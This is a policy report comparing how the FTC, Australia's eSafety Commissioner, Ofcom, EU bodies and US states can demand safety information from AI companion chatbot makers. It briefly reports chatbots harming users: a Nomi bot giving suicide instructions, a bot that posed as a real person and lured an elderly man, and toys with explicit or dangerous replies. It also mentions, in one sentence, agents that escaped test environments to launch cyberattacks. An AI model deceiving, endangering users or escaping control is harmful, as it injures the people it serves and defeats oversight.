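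A/B tests could be particularly revealing because they can show cause and effect, which user surveys rarely do. If a company had randomly given half its users a chatbot that pleaded with them not to leave, it would know how many extra minutes the pleading produced. The FTC's definition of a chatbot's output also includes messages a company sends to bring someone back to the app, so the order should cover tests of those notifications too.

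In Specification 20, the regulator asks about research on settings such as parental controls. Companies must state whether each setting is on by default and how many people in each age group have opted in. The regulator could use these figures to find out, for example, that only 1% of families use a parental dashboard that a company advertises.

In specification 21, the FTC asked for internal metrics on minors' use, including the time of day and any signals in their messages that trigger a review. But it asked only for metrics that the companies already had. A company that logs the time of every message but has never counted how many minors chat after midnight could reasonably reply that it has no such metric. The FTC would have done better to request that number directly, as it did for minutes per day.

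Specification 22 requires companies to list what personal information they collect, where they store it, who can see it and which outsiders receive it. The FTC also asked about summaries and inferences. Inferences matter for AI companions because a company could infer from someone's chats that they are depressed or recently divorced, even if they never entered this on a form. Companies must also state how long they keep data after a user deletes it. Specification 23 requires any other documents that a company used to prepare its answers.

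### Who was left out

The FTC sent no order to the makers of Replika, Nomi or Chai, three apps whose main purpose is companionship. Nomi's absence is especially odd because Meador cited, in a footnote, a news report that a Nomi chatbot had told a user how to kill himself. The FTC could have added two companies to the seven without going through the White House clearance process, which applies to orders sent to ten or more companies.

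In June 2026, Ferguson told the news service MLex (2026) that the FTC chose the companies "very selectively, because we didn't want this thing to last forever". That is a fair argument against sending 50 orders, but a weaker one against sending nine. Character.AI is the only specialist companion service in the study, so if it turns out to be unusually safe or dangerous, the FTC will have no similar company to compare it with.

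The study includes older people, whom the commissioners' resolution named alongside children as vulnerable consumers, but the order puts a 25-year-old and an 85-year-old in the same age group. In February 2026 Rick Scott and Kirsten Gillibrand, who lead the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), wrote to Ferguson about this. They described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke years earlier. He was fatally injured on the way to meet a chatbot that had repeatedly claimed to be a real person and had given him a fake address.

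The senators asked the FTC to widen its inquiry to older adults and people with disabilities, and to examine whether AI companions have safeguards against fraud. They requested a briefing by 27 February. The FTC could have avoided much of this problem by adding an age group for people over 65. When it described the study to the Senate in April, it still mentioned only children and teens.

A month after the first letter, Gillibrand and Tammy Duckworth wrote to Ferguson about toys with built-in chatbots. In the letter (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), they supported the companion study but pointed to products it might miss. A search for "AI toys" on Amazon had returned more than 2,000 results. In tests, some plush toys told users where to find knives or how to light a match, and a plush bunny held sexually explicit conversations.

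The senators urged the FTC to study these toys, investigate toy makers for unproven educational claims and breaches of children's privacy, and seek court orders against deceptive marketing. They also questioned why OpenAI, which says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, was working with the toy company Mattel.

An AI toy would fit the FTC's definition of a companion product, which includes programs that people reach through a device. But the FTC defined users as people who visit through an app or a web browser, so a four-year-old who talks to a chatbot only through a plush bear would be missing from the usage figures, even if the FTC sent the toy's maker the same order. OpenAI's answers may still provide some information about toys, because the FTC asked for its licensing income and agreements.

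### No report yet

By early December 2026, nearly 15 months after sending the orders, the FTC had published no report or preliminary findings. The public information about the study covers only the FTC's questions, not the companies' answers.

The FTC gave the study one paragraph in its testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 15 April 2026. It listed the seven companies and repeated the study's aims, but gave no results or publication date. Holyoak had left the Commission by then.

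FTC chairman Ferguson gave more detail in June, telling MLex that the companies were cooperating, that data was already arriving, and that the report should come out "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He estimated that such studies usually take about five years, so this one would be quick. He hoped the findings would help legislators and guide the FTC's enforcement.

The remark about data came almost eight months after the original deadline, so FTC staff had probably granted extensions or agreed to accept the answers in instalments. One advantage of the delay is that companies that finish late should supply more recent figures, because most of the questions cover the period up to the day a company fully complies.

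In August the FTC's web page for the study, *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*, still showed only the title of the orders. On 30 September the agency confirmed that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. That investigation began in the summer of 2026, amid concern about AI agents that had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. It is separate from the companion study, in which Anthropic never received an order.

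Ferguson told MLex that the last thing the FTC should do is publish a report on an industry that has since changed. The industry may already be changing. In October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). The company offered its AI models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or licence, with an auction scheduled for 1 December. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, urged the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had collected the data legally. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia had also raised questions about the sale.

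The FTC asked Character Technologies who receives its users' data and whether the company makes money by selling that data. If the company answered before it went bankrupt, its sworn report may describe privacy practices that a new owner does not plan to continue.

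## What did Australia learn from four companion services?

Australia published its findings while the FTC was still collecting answers. The eSafety Commissioner sent transparency notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi on 16 October 2025 and released the findings on 24 March 2026 (eSafety, 2026). None of the four had a dependable way to keep children out of adult features, and eSafety found that only Character.AI directed users to help when they typed about self-harm. No company gave a numerical error rate for its safety tools.

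### How a transparency notice works

Under Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021*, the communications minister can set "basic online safety expectations" for online services, and first did so in January 2022. According to eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations Regulatory Guidance* (2025), companies should make sure people can use their services, including any generative AI features, safely. They should also treat children's best interests as a primary consideration when designing a service that children are likely to use.

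Companies must answer when eSafety asks whether they meet these expectations, but they don't have to meet them. A companion service could be fined for refusing to reply, but not merely for admitting that it employed no moderators. The government expected much of the pressure on companies to come from publicity, and told Parliament that the reports would encourage improvement by "imposing reputational costs". eSafety can also publish a statement that a company falls short of the expectations.

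Under the Act, eSafety can send one-off notices (section 56) or periodic notices (section 49), which require a report every 6 to 24 months. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* shows that the four companion services received one-off notices. eSafety can also send an information request, which a company should answer within 30 days but faces no fine if it doesn't. By July 2026, eSafety had sent 27 one-off notices, 8 periodic notices and 11 information requests, and had published eight reports.

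Before choosing which company receives an order, eSafety must consider how many complaints it has received about the service in the past year, any weaknesses in the company's safety practices, and any earlier breaches of the reporting rules. It may also consider whether children use the service and how little the company has published about safety. A company that thinks eSafety chose wrongly can ask a tribunal to review the decision.

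A company that receives a notice has at least 28 days to fill in a template. It cannot withhold information because it is commercially sensitive or because a contract with another firm forbids disclosure. It can only ask eSafety to leave the information out of the published summary, and must give reasons. If the company doesn't collect a figure and cannot obtain it, it should offer the nearest useful data and check that eSafety will accept it. eSafety will not normally let a company avoid a formal notice by volunteering the same information, because it wants to be able to enforce compliance.

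eSafety warned of penalties of up to A$825,000 a day when it announced the companion notices. That is roughly US$545,000, nearly 800 times the $698 a day that a company risks for ignoring an FTC order. (The guidance implies a slightly lower maximum of A$782,500, probably because it uses an old value for the "penalty unit", which Australian law uses to set fines.) Nomi's maker had seven staff, and even a few days of penalties at the Australian maximum could ruin a company that small.

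### Four services over three months

The notices covered July to September 2025. eSafety described the four services as among the most popular companions with Australian children, but in its survey 5% of children had tried Character.AI and 1% or fewer had tried each of the other three. Character.AI reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users of all ages in Australia in June 2025.

The services were quite different. Character.AI filtered sexual content for everyone and had a stricter version for under-18s. Chai and Chub AI let users switch "not safe for work" content on or off. Nomi let users shape a companion by describing its backstory, appearance and preferences.

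eSafety asked how the companies checked ages, enforced their terms of service, staffed their safety work, trained and tested their models, and filtered what users typed and what the chatbots produced. Most of these questions concerned three kinds of material: child sexual exploitation and abuse, self-harm, and pornography. The notices defined all three. Self-harm material included encouragement of eating disorders, and pornography included "high-impact text-based sexual content". This was an improvement on the FTC order, which left "sexually themed" for each company to interpret.

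### Age checks

All the services relied on users to state their own age, on app store age ratings, or on both. Neither method was reliable, because children can lie about their age and Apple's App Store at that time checked ages only if a parent had switched on parental controls.

Character.AI had put the most effort into protecting younger users. Its under-18 version offered fewer characters, gave parents some information about their child's use, and notified users after an hour. But a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have got the adult version. Character.AI, Chub AI and Nomi permanently suspended or banned the accounts of users they discovered were below their minimum age, while Chai took no action.

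Chub AI told eSafety that it had blocked explicit companions for all Australian users since July 2025. But Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted certain content in their country, followed by "Please use a VPN". A VPN can make a user appear to be in another country. Chub AI withdrew from Australia on 1 October, two weeks before eSafety sent the notices.

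### Safety staff and user reports

The companies reported how many people worked on trust and safety at the end of September 2025. They also gave the number of user reports from the previous three months that they had confirmed as breaches of their terms of service. The counts are worldwide.

| Service | Safety staff | Pornography reports | Child sexual exploitation and abuse reports | Self-harm reports |
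|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 6.5 | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | 0 | No specific rule | 47 | No specific rule |
| Nomi | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Character.AI's 37 staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. Chai's 6.5 included engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on safety, so the two figures are not quite comparable. Nomi said that its seven staff shared the safety work, a reasonable answer from such a small company, though it means that no one worked mainly on safety.

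The reports alone don't show which service has the worst problem. Character.AI appears to be the worst by far, but it also has more users than most of its rivals, more people to review complaints, and stricter rules to break. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography, so it had no rule for confirming complaints about it. All 47 of Chub AI's reports about child sexual exploitation concerned drawings and came from "trusted flaggers", people or organisations with relevant expertise.

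Nomi's count of zero complaints about pornography is the least informative number in the table, because adults who want a sexual conversation have no reason to complain when they get one, and a child who lied about their age to get in has even less reason. Readers also cannot convert any of these counts into a rate, because eSafety did not publish the number of users or conversations alongside them.

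### What happened when users mentioned self-harm

Character.AI compared users' messages with a list of terms about suicide and self-harm, and directed users to support when it found a match. In the under-18 version, a classifier also scanned the chatbot's replies. Chub AI did not check users' messages for self-harm.

eSafety's headline findings put Chai with Chub AI and Nomi, as services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm. But Chai gave a different account in reply to another question. It said that when its classifiers detected an intention to self-harm, a specially trained model took over the conversation and provided "resources and de-escalation". Perhaps Chai meant general advice and eSafety was looking for a referral to a crisis service. eSafety did not explain the difference, so the finding is less secure for Chai than for the other two.

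eSafety also asked whether the companies used sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive, negative or neutral. The aim would be to notice when a conversation takes a dark turn, then offer safer replies or alert staff. None of them used it, though Character.AI was working on a system.

Chai had deliberately avoided it, calling it "a technically inappropriate tool for fiction storytelling". Its users write stories with characters, and fiction such as ghost stories often contains bleak sentences. Chai instead tried to classify what users wanted from the conversation. Nomi argued that a well-trained language model learns to recognise distress by itself and can respond with empathy, so it needs no separate detector.

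Chai has a good point, since a horror writer may sound desperate and a person in real danger may write calmly. eSafety replied to this sort of objection by noting that suitably trained language models can understand context and coded language. But such a model does much more than label sentences as positive or negative, and it seems similar to Chai's own method. Nomi's argument is weaker because a chatbot that responds kindly may still fail to mention a crisis line, and nobody at the company would know about the conversation.

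Any tool that reads messages will also miss people who don't say how they feel. In eSafety's survey, only 45% of the children who had felt bad because of a chatbot said they had told the chatbot so at least some of the time.

### Gaps in the filters

A companion service usually runs several AI models, such as one that writes replies and another that draws pictures. A company can filter users' prompts, the models' outputs, or both. Output filters matter because an innocent prompt can still lead to a harmful reply. eSafety asked which models had each kind of filter.

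Character.AI reported filtering prompts on every model, and outputs on every model that produced text, images or video. The other three had gaps:

- Chai filtered prompts on 33% of its models and had no filter on 22%. An outside partner hosted another 11%, and eSafety did not expect filters on the rest. Chai also screened outputs on the relevant models that it hosted itself. It said that the partner checked prompts, but not outputs.
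- Chub AI used a list of banned words to block prompts for child sexual exploitation material on 56% of its models. It had no prompt filters for self-harm or pornography and no output filters at all. It simply chose models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content.
- Nomi filtered prompts for child sexual exploitation material on 67% of its models, and for self-harm and pornography on 50%.

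These percentages are imprecise because each company probably had only a few models. eSafety withheld the number of models, but all of Nomi's percentages are multiples of one sixth, and all of Chai's and Chub AI's are multiples of one ninth. This suggests that Nomi had six models and that Chai and Chub AI had nine each. If so, adding a filter to one model would have raised Nomi's percentage by 17 points.

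They also give every model equal weight. Half of Nomi's models had no prompt filters for self-harm and pornography, including the company's own model, which eSafety elsewhere calls its main one. If that model handled 90% of conversations, the missing filters would have affected at least 90% of conversations, not 50%.

eSafety contradicts itself on Nomi's output filters. In the main text, it says that Nomi had no output checks for self-harm on 17% of its models and none for pornography on 33%. In the description of the accompanying chart, those are the shares of models that did have checks, which would leave 83% and 67% without them. One version must be a mistake. The two agree that Nomi had no output checks for child sexual exploitation material on half its models.

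The companies also differed in what they did after a filter caught something. Nomi suspended people for seven days if they repeatedly tried to generate child sexual exploitation material, which eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Chai nor Nomi stated that it reported such material to the police or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these reports. Character.AI reported images that matched databases of known abuse material, but not new material detected in prompts. These answers may be the most damaging because Australia's binding industry standards, unlike the expectations, require companion services to report both known and new material.

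### Training on users' conversations

Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all fine-tuned their models on users' conversations, which means they trained existing models further to change the models' behaviour. They used both individual users' histories and the combined histories of many users. This can make a companion feel more personal, but the model may also learn unwanted behaviour. If many users steer conversations towards self-harm and the company trains on those chats without filtering them, the next version could be more likely to talk about self-harm with any user.

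The three companies said they took precautions. Character.AI used classifiers to look for all three kinds of harmful material in its fine-tuning data. Chai removed harmful content before training and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise toxic replies. Nomi described a classifier for self-harm and child sexual exploitation, but did not mention one for pornography.

Chub AI did not train on users' chats. All its models came from online communities where people modify AI models and share the results, and it had fine-tuned 56% of them further. It reported checking the data of only 11% of those models for child sexual exploitation material, and did not check any model's data for self-harm or pornography.

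### The missing error rates

eSafety asked for the error rate of each safety tool, which it defined as the percentage of the tool's predictions that were wrong. Chub AI had none. Nomi said that the figures had been available for some tools more than a year earlier, but that it no longer recorded them. Chai rated its tools as having a high, medium or low error rate. Character.AI replied that its monitoring did not produce an error rate, and that it measured "precision and recall" among other things.

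Character.AI's measures, recall and precision, are better than the error rate eSafety requested. Suppose users send a million messages, of which 1,000 are about self-harm. A filter that never flags anything is wrong about only those 1,000, so its error rate is 0.1%, even though it misses every message about self-harm. Its recall, the share of harmful messages it catches, is zero. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, so a filter with low precision interrupts many people unnecessarily for each harmful message it catches.

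If Character.AI measures precision and recall, it should have numbers to report, but eSafety published none. eSafety said it was not commenting on how effective any of the tools were, and it did not test the companies' claims itself. Readers can therefore learn that Character.AI had a self-harm filter on every model, but not what share of dangerous messages the filter caught.

The companies' own tests are a partial substitute. All four said they carried out red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Character.AI and Chai said they regularly tested every model in use, while Chub AI and Nomi tested only some. Nomi said it had held back models that failed its self-harm tests, and Chai said it had retrained its classifiers after finding failures. Chub AI made no changes as a result of its tests during the three months. eSafety published no failure rates, so it is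 hard to know how demanding the tests were.

### Faster and narrower than the US study

The Australian inquiry took just over five months from notices to publication. The FTC expects to publish in 2027, but its study is much broader. eSafety asked four small companies about a single quarter, mostly about whether they had particular precautions, while the FTC asked much larger companies about several years.

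eSafety's findings are also easier to use because it named each company next to its answers. A parent can find out that Nomi had no dedicated safety staff. Because of the FTC's confidentiality rules, American parents may never get such a direct answer about a particular app.

But eSafety's findings contain very little about users. They do not include how many minors used each service, how long they spent on it, or how much money the company made from them, all of which the FTC asked for. The Australian answers also cover only three months, so they cannot show whether anything was getting better or worse.

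The Australian inquiry also left out general-purpose chatbots, which far more children use. According to eSafety, Julie Inman Grant, who was eSafety Commissioner when the report came out, acknowledged that "the lines begin to blur" between companions and the assistants that children use for homework. Character.AI is the only service in both inquiries, so FTC staff can at least compare what the company told them about its filters and safety staff with what it told Australia about the same months.

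### The law that will replace the notices

Australia may soon be able to ask AI companion services better questions. On 25 November 2026 its Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which sets minimum safety standards for online services, including AI chatbots, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). In its *Government response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, the Australian Government had already promised to keep broad reporting powers. Its September draft, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, would replace the notices with "transparency reports".

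In that draft, eSafety could ask about the extent of harm linked to a service, how well the service's safety measures worked, and how it performed against a benchmark set by eSafety. For example, eSafety could tell every companion company to run its self-harm filter on the same set of test messages and report the recall. The maximum penalty for failing to comply would rise from 500 to 6,000 penalty units. The law firm Mallesons points out in *Digital Duty of Care* (2026) that eSafety could also publish a company's report in full, whereas it now publishes only summaries. It would still have to remove personal and confidential information.

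The draft would make quick inquiries harder because every report would have to cover at least six months, so eSafety could not repeat its three-month snapshot of the companion services. The new reporting rules would not start until a year after the law received royal assent. If the final Act keeps that timetable, eSafety will have to rely on the existing notices until late 2027.

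## What powers do other regulators have to demand answers?

eSafety never found out how often the four companions' safety filters failed. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, can order a company to test a filter, and can watch the results over a video call. Regulators also differ in whom they can question, whether they must first suspect a breach of the law, and whether the public gets to see the answers.

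### Which chatbots the UK regulator can reach

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* gives Ofcom these powers. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act covers services where people share content with other users, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things.

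These categories fit companions badly. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot that they want to die, and it encourages them. The company would have broken no duty under the Act if the chatbot wrote the reply without searching the internet, in a private conversation, on a service with no sharing or pornography. Character.AI probably falls within the Act because its users can publish characters for other people to talk to, but a companion that someone designs and talks to alone may fall outside it.

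The gap became a practical problem in January 2026, after people used the Grok account on X to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X and sent it legally binding information requests a week later. But Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. The Act does not generally cover images a chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or people can share them with the chatbot's other users. Ofcom could only keep questioning xAI and consider whether to investigate the company's age checks for pornography.

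Parliament has since given ministers a way to close the gap. The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's online collection *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It added a section to the Online Safety Act that lets ministers extend that Act to other AI chatbots by regulation. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that such regulations, which Parliament would have to approve, could also give Ofcom information-gathering powers over these services. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the law, according to the culture department's press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

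The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* that the new power concerns only illegal content and the use of AI to commit certain crimes. Encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK, so the regulations could cover a chatbot that did so. But it is not a crime for a company to keep a lonely teenager talking for five hours a day, so Ofcom may get no new power to ask how often that happens.

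### Questions and tests

Ofcom can send an information notice to gather material for research or to check whether a company is following the rules, and it does not need to suspect wrongdoing first. It can also question anyone else who appears to have information it needs. Read literally, this power would let Ofcom question the maker of an unregulated companion for a research report, although the company could argue that its product had nothing to do with Ofcom's duties.

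Under the Act, Ofcom can make a company "obtain or generate information", a big advantage over the FTC's order, which requested some figures only if the companies already had them. Ofcom could order a company to use its logs to count the minors who chatted after midnight. The demand must be proportionate, and Ofcom promises in its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) to consider a company's size and the cost of answering. It usually sends a draft first for the company to comment on.

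Ofcom can also require a company to generate information by running a test. Ofcom sets the conditions and can supply password-protected test data. The company's staff run the test, normally on a separate server so that users don't notice. If Ofcom wants to watch, it must give at least seven days' notice. The company then sends Ofcom the results, usually as totals or percentages.

Such a test could show whether a filter can tell real distress from the bleak fiction that Chai's users write. Ofcom could send a companion company 500 messages from people who want to hurt themselves and 500 extracts from horror stories. If the filter flagged 400 of the real messages and 200 of the stories, Ofcom would know that it missed a fifth of the real messages (a recall of 80%) and that a third of its alarms were false (a precision of 67%).

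The test would still depend on the company's honesty. Ofcom cannot operate the system itself, the test server may run a different version from the one teenagers use, and a week is long enough for the company to adjust a filter. Ofcom also expects to use remote viewing only in serious or complex cases.

A regulator can also test a chatbot without an order by signing up as a user. In June 2026 Ofcom announced in its *Transparency notice* (2026) that its researchers would create fictional teenage and adult accounts on services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snap's My AI and Talkie. It expects to publish the findings soon after the end of the year. If the researchers find dangerous replies, Ofcom could use an information notice to find out how many real teenagers have received similar ones. In November it also released a discussion paper on companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

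### When Ofcom suspects a breach

Ofcom has stronger powers over a company that may be breaking the rules or at risk of doing so. It can bring in an outside expert (a "skilled person" in the Act) to write a report at the company's expense. Current and former staff must help the expert.

Ofcom can also summon current and former employees to answer questions during an investigation. They could describe safeguards that their company rejected and nobody wrote down, which the FTC study will probably miss.

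Ofcom can audit a regulated company after giving 28 days' notice. Its staff can inspect the premises, watch the systems at work and interview people who agree to talk. They can do this only on premises in the UK, so audits are of little use against a companion company with no British office. Ofcom can, however, view a company's systems remotely wherever the company is.

Ofcom has investigated at least one companion service, joi.com, which offers AI characters. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026) began on 15 January and was still open in June. Ofcom suspected that the site lacked effective age checks for pornography and that the company had not properly assessed whether children could use it. The site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK, according to *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026), published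 by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Because the case is about age checks, it will probably reveal little about what the chatbots say to people or how attached users become.

### After a child's death

One UK power covers individual conversations, which the FTC mostly avoided. If a coroner investigating a child's death asks for help, Ofcom can order a service to disclose what the child saw, how algorithms brought it to them, how the child interacted with it and what the child wrote. The coroner should name the service and supply any usernames the child had. Ofcom normally passes the company's answers to the coroner unanalysed, even if the company considers them confidential.

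Ofcom can now order services to preserve a dead child's data, and it added this power to its guidance in December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*. A family could learn far more from these records than from any industry study, but the coroner needs to act before the company deletes them.

In March 2026 the UK government proposed making these preservation orders almost automatic. Coroners in England and Wales would notify Ofcom of every reported death of a child aged five or over, unless they were satisfied that the child's online data was irrelevant. Ofcom would then send orders to a group of services popular with children, even if nobody yet knew which ones the child had used.

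However, these powers apply only to services that the Online Safety Act regulates. If a child had confided in an AI companion that the Act does not cover, the coroner could not get the conversations through Ofcom. The powers also do not extend to the deaths of adults.

### Large platforms and AI models in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission has its strongest powers over platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The Commission can send them requests for information before it opens a formal case. It can also inspect their offices and order them to give access to their algorithms.

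Few specialist companions are anywhere near that size. Even if all of joi.com's users lived in the EU, it would need about seven times as many to reach the threshold. National regulators supervise smaller services, but a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit easily into a law about platforms that spread content to the public. The Commission could investigate Grok's deepfakes in January 2026 because Grok was part of X, which is well above the threshold.

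The same law lets independent researchers request internal data from these very large services to study risks such as damage to children's mental health. A national regulator vets the researchers and their plans, and they must make their results freely available. The researchers choose the questions, and nobody has to suspect a violation. A psychologist could request data from Instagram on how long teenagers spend with its AI characters, but could not request the same data from Replika this way.

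The EU's AI Act has no such user threshold for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that these companies' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documents that the companies must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself.

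This power should work well on OpenAI or Google. It is less useful for a small companion company that licenses somebody else's model, because the company makes many of the important decisions after the model is built. The Commission could find out how the supplier tested the model, but not why the companion company instructed it to act like a jealous girlfriend.

### Italy's case against Replika

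Data protection authorities can question companies of any size that handle people's personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets them demand any information they need for their work, audit companies and see the personal data itself, which for an AI companion company includes users' conversations.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika more than two years before the FTC began its study. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risks to children and the lack of age checks. In April 2025 it fined Luka 5 million euros after finding that the company had not identified a proper legal basis for processing users' data and that, at the time of the 2023 order, it had no age checks even though it said it excluded minors. The Garante also opened a second inquiry, asking Luka what data it had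 used to train its language model and how it had assessed the risks.

The Garante published its decision and named the company, so the Italian public learned more about Replika than Americans will from the FTC study, which does not cover the app. But privacy law gives an authority little power to ask whether Replika made a user lonelier. It mainly covers how Luka handled personal data, such as whether the company had a right to store that user's confession of loneliness.

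Privacy law can cover services that online safety law does not. On the day Ofcom explained why it could not investigate illegal images from the standalone Grok, the UK's data protection authority opened an investigation into X and xAI. It planned to examine whether they had processed personal data lawfully and built in suitable safeguards.

### US states

State attorneys general can also send civil investigative demands. In August 2025 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sent them to Meta and Character.AI because he suspected the companies had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools. A week later, 44 attorneys general sent a letter warning 13 companies that they would "be held accountable for their decisions", according to DLA Piper. Unlike Paxton's demands, the letter did not legally require answers.

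Like the FTC's version, these demands depend on a possible violation. Kwon and Casper write that regulators need information to oversee AI systems but can often get it only through oversight. They are discussing systems that companies use internally, but an attorney general who doesn't know that a company rejected a safeguard has the same problem.

California instead requires companies to report regularly. Its companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. So, as with the FTC's definition, a product can count even if its maker does not call it a companion. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and describe their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The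 office must publish data from the reports on its website.

### A yearly report or a one-off order?

A yearly report shows change over time and covers every company that meets the definition, so the small apps missing from the FTC study should have to file too. Companies also know the questions in advance, so they have to start collecting the figures. A company in California cannot lawfully stop counting its crisis referrals the way Nomi stopped recording its error rates.

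The referral counts that companies report under SB 243 are hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, its users may have become more distressed, its filter may have improved, or it may have twice as many users. The law does not require the company to report how many users it has or how many suicidal messages it missed. A company with a useless filter could therefore report very few referrals and look safe.

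A regulator could resolve this with a one-off order asking the same company for its monthly users, its filter's recall, and any internal emails about the increase. Standing reports often contain less detail. Kwon and Casper note that another California law, SB 53, requires the makers of the most advanced AI models to file confidential summaries of risk, but not the underlying test data. They add that the law gives the state no independent way to verify the summaries.

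It is probably best to use both yearly figures and orders, with the figures helping a regulator decide where to send an order. Some regulators can already combine them. Ofcom can require answers to an information notice "at specified intervals", and eSafety can send periodic notices. Either could ask twice a year how many minors chat after midnight, then change the question if companies found a way to evade it.

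### The powers compared

The table includes the FTC's and eSafety's powers for comparison. The fourth column covers only tests that the regulator can order or carry out using its legal powers, because any regulator can open a test account.

| Power | Who must answer | Must the regulator suspect a breach? | Can it test the product? | Does the public see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC 6(b) order | Most companies, but not banks or common carriers | No | No | Usually in a report that hides each company's confidential data |
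| Australia: transparency notice | Online services covered by the government's expectations | No | No | Yes, in a summary that names companies |
| UK: information notice | Regulated services and others with relevant information | No | Yes, for regulated services; company staff run the test | Only if Ofcom publishes them |
| UK: notice about a child's death | Regulated services | No, but a coroner must be investigating | No | Possibly, at an inquest |
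| UK: skilled-person report | Regulated services | Yes, or a risk of one | Through an outside expert | Only if Ofcom publishes them |
| UK: audit | Regulated services with UK premises | No | Yes, on the premises | Only if Ofcom publishes them |
| EU: Digital Services Act request | Mainly services with 45 million or more EU users | No | Yes, using related powers | Not automatically |
| EU: researcher data access | Services with 45 million or more EU users | No | No, researchers receive data | Yes, researchers must publish |
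| EU: AI Act, Article 91 | Makers of general-purpose models | No | Yes, under Article 92 | Not automatically |
| EU: data protection powers | Companies handling personal data | No | Yes, through audits | Often, if the authority issues a decision |
| US states: civil investigative demand | Companies or people with relevant information | Yes, a possible violation | No | Usually only if a case or settlement follows |
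| California: SB 243 yearly report | Companies running companion chatbots | No | No | Yes, on a state website |

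## What did earlier US studies of technology companies find, and how long did they take?

Between 2012 and 2025 the FTC used 6(b) orders to study data brokers, internet providers, social media, investments in AI developers, and personalised pricing. Its staff learned things no outsider could have discovered. For example, some social media companies had software that could identify users as 13 but never identified anyone as 12. But the FTC rarely revealed which company had done what. The social media study, which is the most similar to the companion study, took almost four years.

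| Study | Companies | First orders | Findings published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data brokers | 9 | 18 December 2012 | 27 May 2014 | 17 months |
| Internet providers | 9 | March 2019 | 21 October 2021 | 31 months |
| Social media and video streaming | 9 | 14 December 2020 | 19 September 2024 | 45 months |
| AI partnerships | 5 | January 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 12 months |
| Surveillance pricing (initial findings only) | 8 | 23 July 2024 | 17 January 2025 | 6 months |

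All five studies took less than the five years that Ferguson told MLex was typical. If the FTC publishes the companion study in 2027, it will have taken 16 to 28 months, which is about average for this group. If it takes as long as the social media study did, it will appear in June 2029.

### Data brokers and internet providers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people, most of whom don't know the brokers exist. The FTC sent orders to nine of them in December 2012, according to the law firm Hunton (2012). The FTC (2012) asked where companies such as Acxiom and Intelius got their information, what they did with it, and whether people could correct it or opt out of its sale.

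Seventeen months later, the FTC (2014) concluded that the industry operated with "a fundamental lack of transparency" and asked Congress to consider new laws. Hunton reported at the time that the brokers held billions of pieces of data covering nearly every American consumer and shared data with one another.

One data broker had information on 1.4 billion consumer transactions, and another had 3,000 categories of data for nearly every US consumer, according to the Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group. An outsider who bought a marketing list from a broker could not have counted everything in the broker's database.

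In 2019 the FTC sent orders to six internet providers and three of their advertising companies, some in March and the rest in August. The FTC put the six providers' share of the mobile internet market at about 98%, although Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Report Puts Spotlight Back on ISP Data Collection* cautions that their practices may not be typical of all providers.

Many internet providers collected and shared much more than their customers probably expected, including real-time location data. Perkins Coie's *ISPs, the FTC Has You In Their Crosshairs* adds that some used "supercookies", trackers that people cannot block through their browser or phone settings, and that providers often used data on race and ethnicity for advertising. Outside researchers can sometimes detect a tracker but cannot see how a provider sorts its customers for advertisers.

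### Teenagers' accounts and missing 12-year-olds

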